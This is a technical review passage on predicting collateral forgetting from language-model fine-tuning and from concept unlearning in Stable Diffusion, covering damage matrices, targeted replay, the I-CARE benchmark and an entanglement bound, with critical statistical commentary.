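Both parameter-based measures use the gradient of each passage's loss at the original weights. The first is the inner product of this gradient with the task's gradient, with the sign reversed for fine-tuning. Using it assumes that the whole run moves in the direction of the first step. The second measure replaces the task's gradient with the difference between the final and original weights. This removes any error about how the weights changed, including errors due to the optimiser, but its correlation was even closer to zero.

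One possible reason is that Jin and Ren saved storage by using a random projection to reduce gradients and weight changes to vectors with fewer entries. Such a projection preserves inner products only approximately. If 10,000 entries remained, for example, the typical error would be about 1% of the product of the two vectors' norms, or about 0.01 in the cosine. That is small compared with a cosine of 0.5 but twice as large as a cosine of 0.005.

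Pretraining is another possible reason. At a minimum of the average loss on the upstream data, the gradients of the individual passages sum to zero, so for any weight change, the first-order estimates of harm to some passages cancel the estimated gains for others. A real model is only near such a minimum, but the nearer it is, the more of the average damage must come from curvature, which neither measure includes.

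How far the weights move may matter most. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested a first-order model under favourable conditions. They fine-tuned small added matrices (LoRA) with plain gradient descent and tracked each fact's margin, which is the gap in log probability between the correct answer and its strongest rival. They nudged the parameters in one of eight directions taken from the gradients, replayed the same training batches and recorded how each margin changed. Predictions based on these measurements correlated with the effects of new nudges at between 0.974 and 0.998, in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

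Five predictions about forgetting over a full run nevertheless failed on new data. In the smallest model, Su and Zhang had validated the first-order model for parameter changes of up to 0.08, but forgetting a fact took a change of about 1.4, roughly 18 times as large. Random variation between training batches alone moved the parameters by about 0.77 in 40 steps, so every run left the region where the first-order model was known to work. The optimiser also mattered. Doubling a nudge roughly doubled its effect throughout the run under plain gradient descent, but only for about the first ten steps under Adam.

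Jin and Ren's runs were 25 times longer, though at a much lower learning rate and with all parameters trained, so the distances aren't directly comparable. Still, Su and Zhang's result shows that a first-order estimate can be accurate at the start even when the correlation over a full run is near zero. Su and Zhang also compared each fact's distance from being forgotten, measured on one reference run, with the change in its response to nudges during that run. None of the 1,436 facts for which the distance was greater was forgotten in any test run. Most facts that failed this test were also retained, so it is much better at identifying facts that will be retained than facts that will be forgotten.

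### A 2026 result in favour of gradients

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* that gradients did predict forgetting. They took four multiple-choice benchmarks and five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, trained each model on the questions it had got wrong, and then retested it on the ones it had got right. Among the correctly answered questions whose gradients had a negative inner product with those of the training set, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-3B forgot 37.9% of the most negative third and none of the least negative. The models forgot more of the most negative third in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, although the rates for Llama 3.2-3B on medical questions were close, at 12.6% and 11.1%.

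Several features of the design favoured this outcome. The learning rates were between 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁷, which keeps the parameters close to where the gradients were measured. The new and old questions came from the same benchmark, and comparing the extreme pairs gives a sharper contrast than a correlation over all pairs.

The result also doesn't show that gradients can predict which training sets damage which questions. Yang and colleagues did not divide the inner product by the gradients' lengths, so a question with a large gradient tends to rank high whatever the model is learning. They also used only one training set per model and benchmark, so their data can't distinguish questions that are easily forgotten in general from those that this training set in particular damages.

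Their intervention is better evidence that gradients matter. They froze every parameter whose gradients on the new and old questions had opposite signs, using about half of the old questions to choose the parameters. On the other half, Qwen2.5-1.5B forgot 10.9% of MMLU questions instead of 26.0%, and 11.6% of medical questions instead of 50.4%. With ordinary replay of the same old questions, it forgot 14.4% and 20.4%. A gradient measure can thus help prevent forgetting among similar questions even if it cannot rank damage across a whole training corpus.

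### Simple patterns in the damage

Although no measure of the content predicted damage in Jin and Ren's matrices, the matrices are quite regular. On the OLMo models, a rank-one approximation accounts for more than half of the variation, and a rank-three approximation accounts for about 69%.

How well a low-rank approximation fits varies between model families. In a comparison on the same 19 tasks, a rank-three approximation explained more than 88% of the variation in Pythia and MPT, about 75% in OLMo-7B and about 65% in OLMo2, so newer and more capable families need a higher rank. Raising the learning rate for OLMo-7B from 2×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁶ increased the share explained from 75% to 96%, but also made the model forget far more of everything. Harsh training seems to damage passages in much the same pattern whatever the task. However, the share was also higher with LoRA (93%), which caused less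 forgetting than training all the parameters, so severity isn't the whole explanation.

Receiving hubs would produce this fit, but the fit alone doesn't establish that they exist, because the matrix would also be rank one if all passages were equally vulnerable. On OLMo, three patterns leave about 30% of the variation unexplained, and some of that must depend on the particular combination of task and passage.

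Similarity plays a different role in the additional patterns. In OLMo-1B, the second pattern was strongest for three tasks that all ask whether one sentence follows from another. These related tasks damaged related sets of passages, even though the passages did not resemble the tasks. In OLMo-7B, learning to summarise harmed pages from the programming site Stack Overflow less, while learning certain paraphrasing tasks harmed them more. Most patterns had no such link to a source of text.

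To explore why some matrices are more complicated, Jin and Ren trained simple networks on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 90 degrees, then fine-tuned them on one new rotation. A rank-one approximation explained more than 80% of the variation when the new rotation lay outside the original range, but only about 50% when it lay inside. Damage was therefore more specific to the task when the new material overlapped with what the network already knew. They suggest that broader knowledge makes the matrices of newer language models more complicated in the same way. If this carries over to unlearning, general fragility should matter less there than in fine-tuning, because the target is by definition something the model knows.

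None of this explains why certain passages are fragile. One possible factor is how the model first learned them. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on general text, then on texts about music, and finally on chemistry. Some models also saw part of the music data during the first stage. All the models predicted music text about equally well after the second stage, but those that had seen music data early forgot less of it during the chemistry training. The music and chemistry texts were the same for all the models, so their similarity in meaning cannot explain the difference.

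Fragility also persists across runs in image classifiers, though only partly. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) reports correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 between two runs in how readily each image was forgotten during fine-tuning. The runs differed only in their random seed, whereas a hub would have to be fragile across different tasks.

### Predicting damage from 30 examples

If damage follows a few recurring patterns, a developer could predict it for a new task without considering the task's content. Jin and Ren treat this as a matrix completion problem, like estimating a viewer's missing film ratings. They fine-tune the model on the new task, measure the damage to 30 random upstream examples, and estimate the rest from these measurements and the damage recorded for earlier tasks.

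They tested three versions. The additive version gives each task one number and each example another, then adds the two. The nearest-neighbour version finds earlier tasks that did similar damage to the 30 examples and averages their rows. The matrix factorisation version fits several patterns, as in the low-rank analysis.

For comparison, Jin and Ren adapted a method from their earlier paper, *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), which forecast whether correcting one mistake would make a model forget a given example. The adapted method passes text embeddings of the task and the example through two trained layers and uses the inner product of the outputs as its prediction.

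In the clearest test, each method predicts which correct answers the instruction-tuned OLMo model will lose. The F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, combines the share of predicted losses that occur with the share of actual losses that the method predicts. The second column covers tasks from collections that were not used to fit the predictor.

| Method | F1, similar tasks | F1, different tasks |
|---|---|---|
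| Matrix factorisation | 58.16 | 42.91 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.87 | 44.11 |
| Additive | 55.81 | 43.57 |
| Trained embeddings | 55.46 | 42.95 |

All four methods score close to one another and far better than random guessing, which scores 6.4. The additive version does almost as well as matrix factorisation, although it has no term for the particular pair of task and example. Most of the predictable forgetting here therefore depends on how harmful the task is and how fragile the example is.

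The embedding method's trained layers learn from past forgetting, so they can learn which kinds of text are easily forgotten as well as which texts resemble a task. Its score therefore doesn't show that semantic similarity predicts forgetting. Adding embeddings to matrix completion raised the F1 score on similar tasks to 59.36, which suggests that content adds a little information, but the score fell slightly on different tasks.

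How much pair-specific patterns improve predictions also depends on the model. When predicting the rise in log perplexity on similar tasks, matrix factorisation had a 22% smaller error than the additive version on MPT, but its error was less than 4% smaller on OLMo-7B and less than 1% smaller on OLMo-1B.

### Replaying the examples most at risk

Jin and Ren then tested whether these predictions help prevent forgetting. In most runs, they replayed a batch of eight upstream examples every 32 steps, or about 250 examples in a run of 1,000 steps. They drew examples with high predicted damage more often, and measured forgetting on 10,000 others that they never replayed.

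Replay based on matrix factorisation reduced forgetting significantly more than random replay in most setups. On OLMo-1B, choosing replay examples by gradient inner product was no better than choosing them at random.

The additive version also beat random replay, which is the paper's best evidence for receiving hubs. The probability of drawing example $j$ during task $i$ is proportional to $\exp(\hat z_{ij}/\tau)$, where $\hat z_{ij}$ is the predicted damage and $\tau$ is a constant. If the prediction is $\alpha_i+\beta_j$, then $\alpha_i$ scales every example's weight equally and cancels out, so the additive version favours the same examples whatever the task. Its advantage must therefore come from replaying examples that are fragile in general. The test examples were never replayed, so the benefit extended beyond the replayed examples.

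The practical gain from targeted replay looks small. Jin and Ren show the reduction in upstream forgetting only in charts, and the benchmark scores they tabulate for the instruction-tuned model hardly differ between fine-tuning with targeted replay, random replay and no replay. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the score was 18.20 before fine-tuning, 17.21 after fine-tuning without replay, 17.37 with random replay and 17.43 with targeted replay. A score for following instructions fell from 39.93 to about 21 in all three cases. None of the benchmark gains from targeted replay was statistically significant.

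## Text-to-image models: unlearning 100 entities one at a time

*I-CARE* provides matrices of the damage from unlearning itself, whereas Jin and Ren's record damage from fine-tuning. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model that generates images from written prompts. They removed one entity, such as a person or a dog breed, had the altered model generate images of 100 entities, and compared these with the original model's images. They then went back to the original model and removed the next entity.

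### The design

The study has three tasks, which cover 100 people, 100 dog breeds, and 100 scenes such as a ski slope or a pharmacy. Three unlearning methods each removed every entity, one per model, which gave 900 unlearned models. Each model then generated four images of every entity in its task, for a total of 360,000 images.

The emitter is the entity that a run removes, and a receiver is any entity the researchers check for damage. Vision Unlearning's *vision_unlearning.benchmarks.I_care*, the documentation for the study's software, puts emitters in the rows of the damage matrix and receivers in the columns. For each task and method, the diagonal measures forgetting of the emitter itself, and the other 9,900 cells measure collateral damage.

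The researchers chose entities that resemble each other to cause as much collateral damage as possible. They excluded pairs in which one entity contains the other, such as George W. Bush and "the USA president during 9/11", because removing one should affect the other. Within each task, they balanced the entities by attributes. The people, for instance, are artists, athletes and politicians at four levels of fame.

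The study uses five measures of damage:

| Measure | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| ΔCLIP | Change in how well the images match the entity's name |
| ΔDINO | Agreement between image embeddings before and after unlearning |
| ΔBRISQUE | Change in visible distortion, estimated without a reference image |
| RMSE | Pixel-by-pixel difference |
| SSIM | Agreement in image structure |

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, trained to give matching texts and images similar embeddings. The CLIP score is the cosine between the embeddings of a prompt and an image, usually multiplied by 100. A negative ΔCLIP means the images match the name less well than before unlearning. The score drops a lot if a basketball court turns into a moon, but only a little if the court's layout changes. The researchers consider ΔCLIP the most meaningful of the five measures, but they describe all of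 them as noisy and sensitive only to severe damage.

Four measures capture how similar two entities are before unlearning. CLIP similarity is the cosine between the CLIP text embeddings of their names. DINO similarity uses DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text labels, to compare images of the two entities generated by the original model. Activation similarity compares the average outputs of the model's cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the image. Attribute similarity is the overlap between the entities' annotated attributes, such as occupation.

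Only the attribute measure relies directly on human categories. Activation similarity is measured inside the model before unlearning. CLIP similarity is not fully independent of that model either, because Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder.

### Three methods at roughly equal strength

The three methods protect other entities in different ways, which affects what a correlation between similarity and damage can show. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) works from names and needs no images. The researchers used its recommended settings, which explicitly preserve concepts close in meaning to the target. If this protection works, it will weaken the correlation they were looking for.

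SPARE replaces the target with another concept. Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, train the model to minimise

$$\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_0(x_t,c_r)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_r)\|^2+\lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_0(x_t,c_o)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_f)\|^2.$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the original model's estimate of the noise in a partly noised image $x_t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the current model's. The first term keeps the two estimates equal on prompts from the retain set, $c_r$. The second makes the current model's estimate for the target's name, $c_f$, match the original model's estimate for the replacement, $c_o$. *I-CARE* used "child" as the replacement for people, "cat" for breeds, and, in the examples, "the moon" for scenes.

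MUNBa treats forgetting and retention as two players in a game, bargaining over each update. Like SPARE, it trains on images from a forget set and a retain set, and the study design requires every retain set to include all the other entities. For these two methods, the study therefore measures damage to entities they are trained to preserve.

More thorough forgetting tends to do more damage elsewhere. To compare methods fairly, the researchers adjusted each method's settings by hand until ΔCLIP was as similar as possible across methods, on both forgotten and retained entities. They applied this "equalisation" to people and scenes, but not breeds. Matching ΔCLIP on retained entities also removes some of the difference in damage that the comparison should show.

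Equalisation only partly worked. Measured by ΔCLIP, UCE did the least damage on average, SPARE somewhat more, and MUNBa far more. A few runs failed completely. For example, after MUNBa removed the Tibetan terrier, the model generated only noise.

### Regressions of damage on similarity

The study ran 180 regressions, one for each combination of five damage measures, four similarity measures, three tasks and three methods. Each regression used the 9,900 pairs of different entities. The software excludes pairs that match an entity with itself because they would inflate the correlation: an entity is perfectly similar to itself and is usually damaged most by its own removal.

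No similarity measure predicted any damage measure well across all tasks and methods. The researchers fitted models that combined several similarity measures and allowed for non-linear relationships, but these did no better than the best single measure. They conclude that none of their measures is likely to be useful for predicting damage in a completely new task.

Some combinations showed a relationship. When SPARE removed scenes, CLIP similarity had a correlation of −0.278 with ΔDINO. A low ΔDINO means the images changed a lot, so scenes with names closer to the target's tended to change more, but this accounts for only about 8% of the variation. For the same method and task, the correlations between activation similarity, calculated separately for each layer, and ΔCLIP averaged 0.16 in absolute value and reached about 0.27 in the strongest layers.

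In most analyses, the Pearson correlation was higher than the rank-based Spearman correlation. The researchers infer that a few influential data points produce much of the relationship. Those points could be flukes, or they could reflect a real effect that is confined to very close pairs.

### How often the most similar entity is among the worst hit

To look at close pairs directly, the researchers checked whether the entity most similar to each target was among the five most damaged. If similarity had no bearing on damage, the chance of this in a single run would be 5/99, or about 5%, because there are 99 entities besides the target.

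When SPARE removed scenes, this happened in 56 of the 100 runs, as measured by activation similarity and ΔCLIP. SPARE was less predictable on people and breeds, but still clearly the most predictable method. MUNBa's counts were barely above chance overall. A count of 56 can occur alongside a correlation below 0.3, because an effect confined to the closest pairs has little influence on a correlation over all pairs.

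The researchers used activation similarity because it was the strongest predictor of the four, so the count is somewhat inflated, though choosing the best of four measures can't plausibly explain the difference between five and 56. More importantly, activation similarity is internal to the model, so the result is good evidence that the model's internal representation of a scene helps predict damage, but weaker evidence that similarity in meaning does.

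Fragile entities, which are easily damaged whichever target is unlearned, could also raise the count. If the same five scenes were always the most damaged, the test would succeed whenever one of them was closest to the target. To explain the whole result, one of those five would have to be the closest neighbour of each of 56 targets, which seems unlikely. Shuffling the similarity scores between targets, while keeping each entity's overall damage the same, would give a more accurate chance rate than 5/99.

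Even this strongest result leaves most of the worst damage unexplained. Across the 100 lists of the five worst-hit scenes, the most similar scenes account for 56 of the 500 entries, or 11%. A retain set that covered only the most similar scene would usually miss at least four of the five worst-hit scenes.

In one run, a person grouping sports venues together would have predicted the damage better than a computed similarity did. After SPARE replaced the indoor ice rink with the moon, the five most damaged scenes were a hockey arena, a ski slope, a wrestling ring, a velodrome and a boxing ring. A waterfall and an oil refinery were damaged less than the boxing ring, even though both were closer to the rink by the similarity measure that correlated most strongly with damage in that run.

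When UCE removed the giant schnauzer, the four most similar breeds were also the four most damaged. Measured by ΔCLIP, the Russian black terrier and the bouvier des Flandres were damaged even more than the schnauzer itself. UCE had removed the beard and eyebrows that distinguish the schnauzer, but the model still generated a large dog.

### Reasons the correlations could be too low

The researchers disclose that they mistakenly used different random seeds for the before and after images of people and scenes, a problem they corrected only for breeds. A diffusion model starts from random noise set by the seed, so different seeds produce different images of the same thing even without unlearning. Some of the measured damage is therefore just this normal difference, especially with RMSE and SSIM, which compare images directly.

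Random noise of this kind weakens correlations. If it made up half the variance in a damage measure, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.28. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the nearest-neighbour test worked better on scenes, which had the mistake, than on breeds, which did not.

The choice of entities also limits the correlation. All the breeds are dogs, so their similarities cover a narrow range. Suppose the correlation between similarity and damage were 0.60 across all kinds of concepts. If similarity varied only a third as much among dog breeds and the relationship were otherwise the same, the correlation among breeds would be about 0.24. Consistent with this explanation, the scenes are the most varied of the three sets and gave the clearest results. The study can show that similarity poorly predicts which dog breeds will be damaged, but it doesn't test whether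 removing a breed harms images of other dogs more than images of football fields.

The regressions also pool all cells without adjusting for how harmful each run was or how fragile each receiver is. A MUNBa run that turns everything into noise adds a lot of damage unrelated to similarity. The nearest-neighbour test avoids this problem because it ranks damage within a single run.

SPARE's results also vary with the concept that replaces the target. Mola and colleagues warn that standard evaluation scores depend heavily on how far the replacement's meaning is from the target's. *I-CARE* used deliberately destructive replacements to make damage easier to see, and some damaged scenes took on features of the moon. Damage may therefore depend on how readily a scene takes on those features as well as on its similarity to the target. After SPARE removed the football field, basketball courts showed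 traces of the moon under most prompts, but a prompt for a court crowded with people produced normal sports venues. Apart from this case, using ten prompts instead of one changed the results very little in a small test on ten scenes.

The correlation, whatever its true value, concerns the images and not the parameters. The researchers calculated no gradients, and activation similarity compares layer outputs rather than showing which weights a change would affect. Two entities could be strongly coupled in the parameters and still show little damage because the retain term held both in place. The researchers suggest that future work examine conflicts between forgetting and retention gradients.

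### Changing the retain set

A small experiment shows how much collateral damage the retain set can hide. The researchers used SPARE to remove the football field with three retain sets: the standard one, one with only sport scenes, and one with none. They measured ΔCLIP on ten scenes, and a more negative number means more damage.

| Scene | Standard | Sport only | No sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (target) | −9.9 | −15.2 | −14.6 |
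| Basketball court, indoor | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Basketball court, outdoor | −13.0 | 0.1 | −15.9 |
| Tennis court, indoor | −6.3 | −1.6 | −15.6 |
| Tennis court, outdoor | −7.2 | −0.4 | −14.6 |
| Rainforest | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Ocean | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Abbey | 0.1 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Oast house | −1.3 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Pharmacy | 3.3 | −1.4 | 0.3 |

The last two columns show that similarity to the target mattered a great deal when the retain set didn't protect a scene. When the retain set left out sport scenes, the four courts lost an average of 15.4 points, slightly more than the target, the football field. When it left out the other five scenes, those five lost an average of only 1.1 points. The target lost about 15 points in both cases, so the strength of forgetting can't explain the difference.

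Protection reduced the courts' average loss from 15.4 points to 0.5. The similarity between a basketball court and a football field was the same in all three runs, so no measure based only on the pair could have predicted these different outcomes. This is probably partly why the 180 regressions found so little, because they measured the damage that remained after each method's safeguards against it.

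The standard set protected the courts poorly, even though it was supposed to include them. They may have appeared less often among the many other scenes. For this target, a retain set of close neighbours worked much better than a broad one and lowered the score of each unrelated scene by about a point.

The experiment tested only one target, which the researchers chose because removing it did a lot of damage, and one method, which they chose for its clear patterns. The model did well on courts, but it was training on them, so the results do not show that protecting some sport scenes would protect others outside the retain set.

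### Attributes and indirect paths

Grouping entities by attribute gives some support to the idea that damage stays within human-defined categories. With SPARE, unlearning a sport scene did more damage to other sport scenes than to non-sport scenes, and unlearning a non-sport scene did more damage to other non-sport scenes. Unlearning a politician mostly damaged other politicians, and unlearning an athlete mostly damaged other athletes, but unlearning an artist did not damage other artists significantly more than it damaged anyone else. With UCE, removing a sheepdog or cattle dog breed did the most severe damage to the entities it affected most, and removing a spitz or primitive breed did the least.

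These averages have many exceptions. When the researchers arranged the matrix for people by nationality and fame, they saw no large-scale pattern, although American politicians stood out as a group when the similarity matrix was arranged the same way. Removing George W. Bush harmed people throughout the embedding space. Megawati Sukarnoputri, a former president of Indonesia, had little similarity to most of the others, but the damage from removing her, and the damage to her when others were removed, was not unusual.

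Some of the attribute findings may also be due to chance. The researchers tested each attribute against 49 summaries of damage under each of three methods, for a total of 147 tests per attribute. At the usual 5% threshold, an irrelevant attribute would produce about seven significant results on average. Because the summaries overlap, these would tend to come in clusters.

The researchers also considered whether damage might travel through intermediate entities. They treated the damage matrix as a network, with an arrow from emitter to receiver wherever damage exceeded a threshold. The minimum cut between two entities is the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no path from one to the other. In an invented example, unlearning "hammer" damages "saw" by 5 and "drill" by 3, unlearning "saw" damages "ladder" by 2, and unlearning "drill" damages "ladder" by 4. The minimum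 cut from "hammer" to "ladder" consists of the arrows from "hammer" to "drill" and from "saw" to "ladder", with a total weight of 5.

In the actual data, removing the tennis player Kim Clijsters had a slight effect on the American politician John Ashcroft. No arrow among the strongest 10% connected them directly. The minimum cut was three arrows, which led to the tennis player David Nalbandian, the singer Natalie Maines and the racing driver Michael Schumacher. The researchers found loose links between these three people and both Clijsters and Ashcroft, but no clear, interpretable pattern in this or other examples.

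Such a path is also hard to read as a mechanism, because its arrows come from separate runs. The arrow from Clijsters to Nalbandian comes from a run that removed Clijsters, and the arrow from Nalbandian to Ashcroft from one that removed Nalbandian. In the Clijsters run, a single set of parameter changes affected both Nalbandian and Ashcroft, so the damage need not have passed through Nalbandian to reach Ashcroft. The researchers conjecture that protecting the intermediate entities would reduce the damage, but they have not tested this.

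### Entities that improved

Unlearning one entity sometimes improved the model's images of others. For 2.7% of the removed entities across all runs, ΔCLIP correlated positively and significantly with at least one similarity measure, meaning that images of similar entities tended to improve. The effect was strongest for Michael Schumacher. After his removal, the people whose images improved most were the swimmer Ian Thorpe, the politician Donald Rumsfeld, the singer Lance Bass, the actress Ludivine Sagnier and Rubens Barrichello, another racing driver.

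Improvement is possible in principle, since two examples can have gradients with a negative inner product. But chance could explain the 2.7% figure. If similarity had no effect in any run, a two-sided test at the 5% level would find a significant positive correlation about 2.5% of the time with one similarity measure, and more often with four. The researchers acknowledge that these cases could be statistical anomalies. Similarly, the pharmacy in the retain-set experiment gained 3.3 points with the standard set but lost 1.4 with the sport-only set.

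### Whether the matrices contain hubs

The study calculates the average damage that each entity causes and receives, which a search for hubs requires. But the researchers mainly compare these averages with attributes and don't identify entities that stand out in many runs. They also don't report how much of the variation in each matrix could be explained by row and column effects.

The best hint of hubs is that, with SPARE, more famous people tended both to cause and to receive more damage. Under the first-order estimate, a common gradient direction would produce this pattern by making the same concepts hubs for both causing and receiving damage. However, the finding for receivers uses SSIM on images of people, where the seed mistake matters most. If images of famous people vary more in pose or setting, two images from different seeds will differ more, even without unlearning.

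The seed mistake could also make some entities look like receiving hubs when they aren't. If every run used the same original images for comparison, an entity whose four original images happened to turn out unusually well would appear damaged in all 100 runs. Emitting hubs are uncertain because each method removed each entity only once, so a target whose removal harms other entities looks the same as a failed run, such as the one for the Tibetan terrier.

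An entity that ranked near the top under all three methods would be a much more convincing hub, particularly among the breeds, where the seeds were correct. The results for every pair of entities are public, so anyone could check this without running unlearning again.

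## Text-to-image models: overlap in activations and damage to related concepts

*I-CARE* found no similarity measure that reliably predicts which entities unlearning will damage. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that some targets are harder to remove cleanly than others because related concepts produce overlapping activations inside the model. They present a proof that this overlap sets a minimum on the disturbance that thorough unlearning causes.

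### The entanglement coefficient

Wang and colleagues record the output of one cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at step 25 of the 50 steps that produce an image. They average it over image positions, so each prompt gives one vector. The vectors from all prompts whose images show concept $c$ form its activation region. Isolated points have no volume, so the region is widened to include everything within a distance $\rho$ of a point, which gives $R_c^{(\rho)}$. The entanglement coefficient of a target $u$ is the share of its widened region that other concepts also occupy:

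$$\kappa(u,\rho)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\Bigl(R_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c^{(\rho)}\Bigr)}{\mathrm{vol}\bigl(R_u^{(\rho)}\bigr)}$$

κ is 0 if no other concept overlaps the target's region and 1 if other concepts cover the region completely. Each target has a single κ, so κ can indicate which targets cause high collateral damage when removed, but not which other concepts will be damaged.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly in so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues use an estimate, $\hat\kappa$. For each target, they pick ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated controls, and run every concept through the same 50 prompt templates. A candidate counts as a neighbour if its average activation is close enough to the target's, with the cut-off set at the 25th percentile of the cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) between all pairs of concepts in the pool. $\hat\kappa$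 is the share of the target's vectors that lie within $\rho$ of at least one neighbour's vector, where $\rho$ is the median distance between two of the target's own vectors.

The estimate for horse is 0.81. Mare alone covers 78% of the horse vectors, mare and pony together cover 81%, and the other five neighbours add nothing. Castle's six neighbours, which include fortress, palace and citadel, each cover only 5% to 12% of its vectors and together cover 27%.

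κ measures overlap in activations, not semantic category. Castle has almost as many close relatives as horse, but the model gives them more distinct activations. The difference between overlap and category is clearer in two targets that Wang and colleagues added later. All seven neighbours of snake are kinds of snake, and all seven of car's are kinds of car, yet $\hat\kappa$ is 0.37 for snake and 0.83 for car. Human judgement still affects the estimate, because a concept that nobody included as a candidate cannot raise it.

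The value for castle is also unstable. It is 0.77 at step 10 and 0.20 at step 40, and it ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers. On SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, it is 0.72, which puts castle above cat (0.65) but below dog (0.92). The network, its text encoding and the layer all differ between the two models, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. Early in generation, when the model sets the broad layout, its activations for a castle and a palace may still be similar, which would explain the high value at step 10. The same explanation could apply to SDXL if the measurement there was taken at a similarly early stage. Because $\hat\kappa$ describes a concept in a particular model at a particular layer and step, a developer would have to measure it again for each model.

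One of the paper's stability checks also contradicts its other figures. Wang and colleagues report that a stricter cut-off leaves castle with a single neighbour and $\hat\kappa$ unchanged at 0.27. But one neighbour cannot give 0.27 if no neighbour covers more than 12% of castle's vectors.

### The bound and its argument

The theorem relates κ to three other quantities:

- $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the unlearned model's image shows the target. Perfect forgetting means $\varepsilon=0$.
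- $\gamma$ is a limit on how far unlearning moves the activations of other concepts, averaged over their prompts with every concept weighted equally.
- $L$ is a limit on sensitivity. If two activations are a distance $d$ apart, the probabilities that their images show the target differ by at most $L\,d$.

The bound is

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

The proof starts from the assumption that a prompt for the target produced it with probability 1 before unlearning. Afterwards the probability is at most $\varepsilon$, so it has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$. Since the probability can't change by more than $L$ per unit of distance the activation moves, the activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Some prompts for other concepts also have activations in the overlapping part of the target's region, and a further assumption is that these activations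 move at least as far. If a share $\kappa$ of all prompts for other concepts fall there, the activations for those concepts move by at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$ on average.

Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at 0.174. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the target's activations must then move by about 5.5, and the minimum $\gamma$ is about 1.5 for castle and 4.9 for dog.

The last step is the weakest, because κ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with other regions, while the argument depends on the share of the other concepts' prompts that fall in the overlap. The proof assumes that these shares are equal, on the grounds that activations spread evenly over each region. But evenly spread activations give a different number. Suppose the target's region has a volume of 10, of which 8 overlaps with other regions, and those other regions have a combined volume of 1,000. Then κ is 0.8,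 but only 0.8% of the other concepts' activations fall in the overlap, and the minimum average movement is 100 times smaller than the theorem gives. The claim is more plausible for the target's close neighbours alone, and the experiments mostly measure those.

The proof also treats an activation near the target's as if it were a target activation. A pony prompt is in the overlap if its activation lies within $\rho$ of a horse activation. The sensitivity limit by itself then requires the pony activation to move by only $(1-\varepsilon)/L-\rho$, which could be much less than $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

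The evidence for the sensitivity limit is also weak. Wang and colleagues compared hundreds of prompt pairs and none exceeded 0.174, but they set that limit above the points they had observed. They also tested only the original model, whereas the proof compares the original model with the unlearned one.

Even a valid bound would apply to how far activations move, not to the damage. $L$ only caps the effect of a movement, so a pony's activation could move a long way and the model could still produce a pony.

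### Thirteen methods and five targets

The main experiment applies 13 unlearning methods to five target concepts (castle, cat, horse, bear and dog). A CLIP classifier assigns each generated image one of 65 labels. Neighbour preservation is the classifier's accuracy on a neighbour after unlearning, as a percentage of its accuracy before, averaged over the target's neighbours. Control preservation is the same measure for the three unrelated controls. Wang and colleagues also use indirect prompts, such as "a jockey at the racetrack", to test whether the model generates the target again when the prompt doesn't name it.

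STEREO and SEOT are near opposite extremes in how well they remove the target and preserve its neighbours. STEREO searches for text embeddings that bring the target back, then trains the model to suppress them. Indirect prompts recovered the target in only 3.5% of its images, down from 58.7% before unlearning, but neighbour preservation was 18.0. SEOT adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation without changing the model's weights. Its neighbour preservation was 85.1, but indirect prompts recovered the target 24.5% of the time.

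No method averaged above both 90% erasure on direct prompts and 80 on neighbour preservation. TRUST, which fine-tunes only neurons associated with the target, came closest, with 94.2% erasure and a preservation score of 76.4. UCE had the highest preservation score (88.6), with 80.6% erasure. UCE has an option to name concepts to preserve. *I-CARE* used it, but Wang and colleagues didn't, so their result doesn't show how well UCE can perform.

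To test the role of κ, they measured how far fine-tuning methods moved the activations of each target's neighbours. The table compares STEREO with ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which trains the model to steer away from the target.

| Target | $\hat\kappa$ | STEREO: movement | STEREO: neighbour preservation | ESD: movement | ESD: neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 75.9 | 32.0 | 128.4 | 83.0 |
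| Cat | 0.77 | 234.2 | 27.6 | 194.8 | 87.4 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 233.4 | 14.7 | 213.6 | 81.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 240.9 | 13.8 | 221.0 | 58.0 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 257.0 | 1.8 | 235.4 | 93.5 |

For STEREO, the rank correlation between $\hat\kappa$ and movement is 0.90. A random ordering of the five targets would give a correlation at least that high about 4% of the time (5 of 120 possible orders). But four of the targets are animals with similar values, and most of the contrast is between them and castle. Among the animals alone, the correlation is 0.80, and a random ordering would give one at least that high one time in six. Cat and horse differ by two prompts out of 50.

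The theorem also requires both quantities to come from the same layer, but they come from different layers. At the layer where Wang and colleagues measured movement, $\hat\kappa$ is 0.36 for cat, 0.39 for castle, 0.61 for horse, 0.76 for dog and 0.91 for bear. With those values, STEREO's correlation falls to 0.60.

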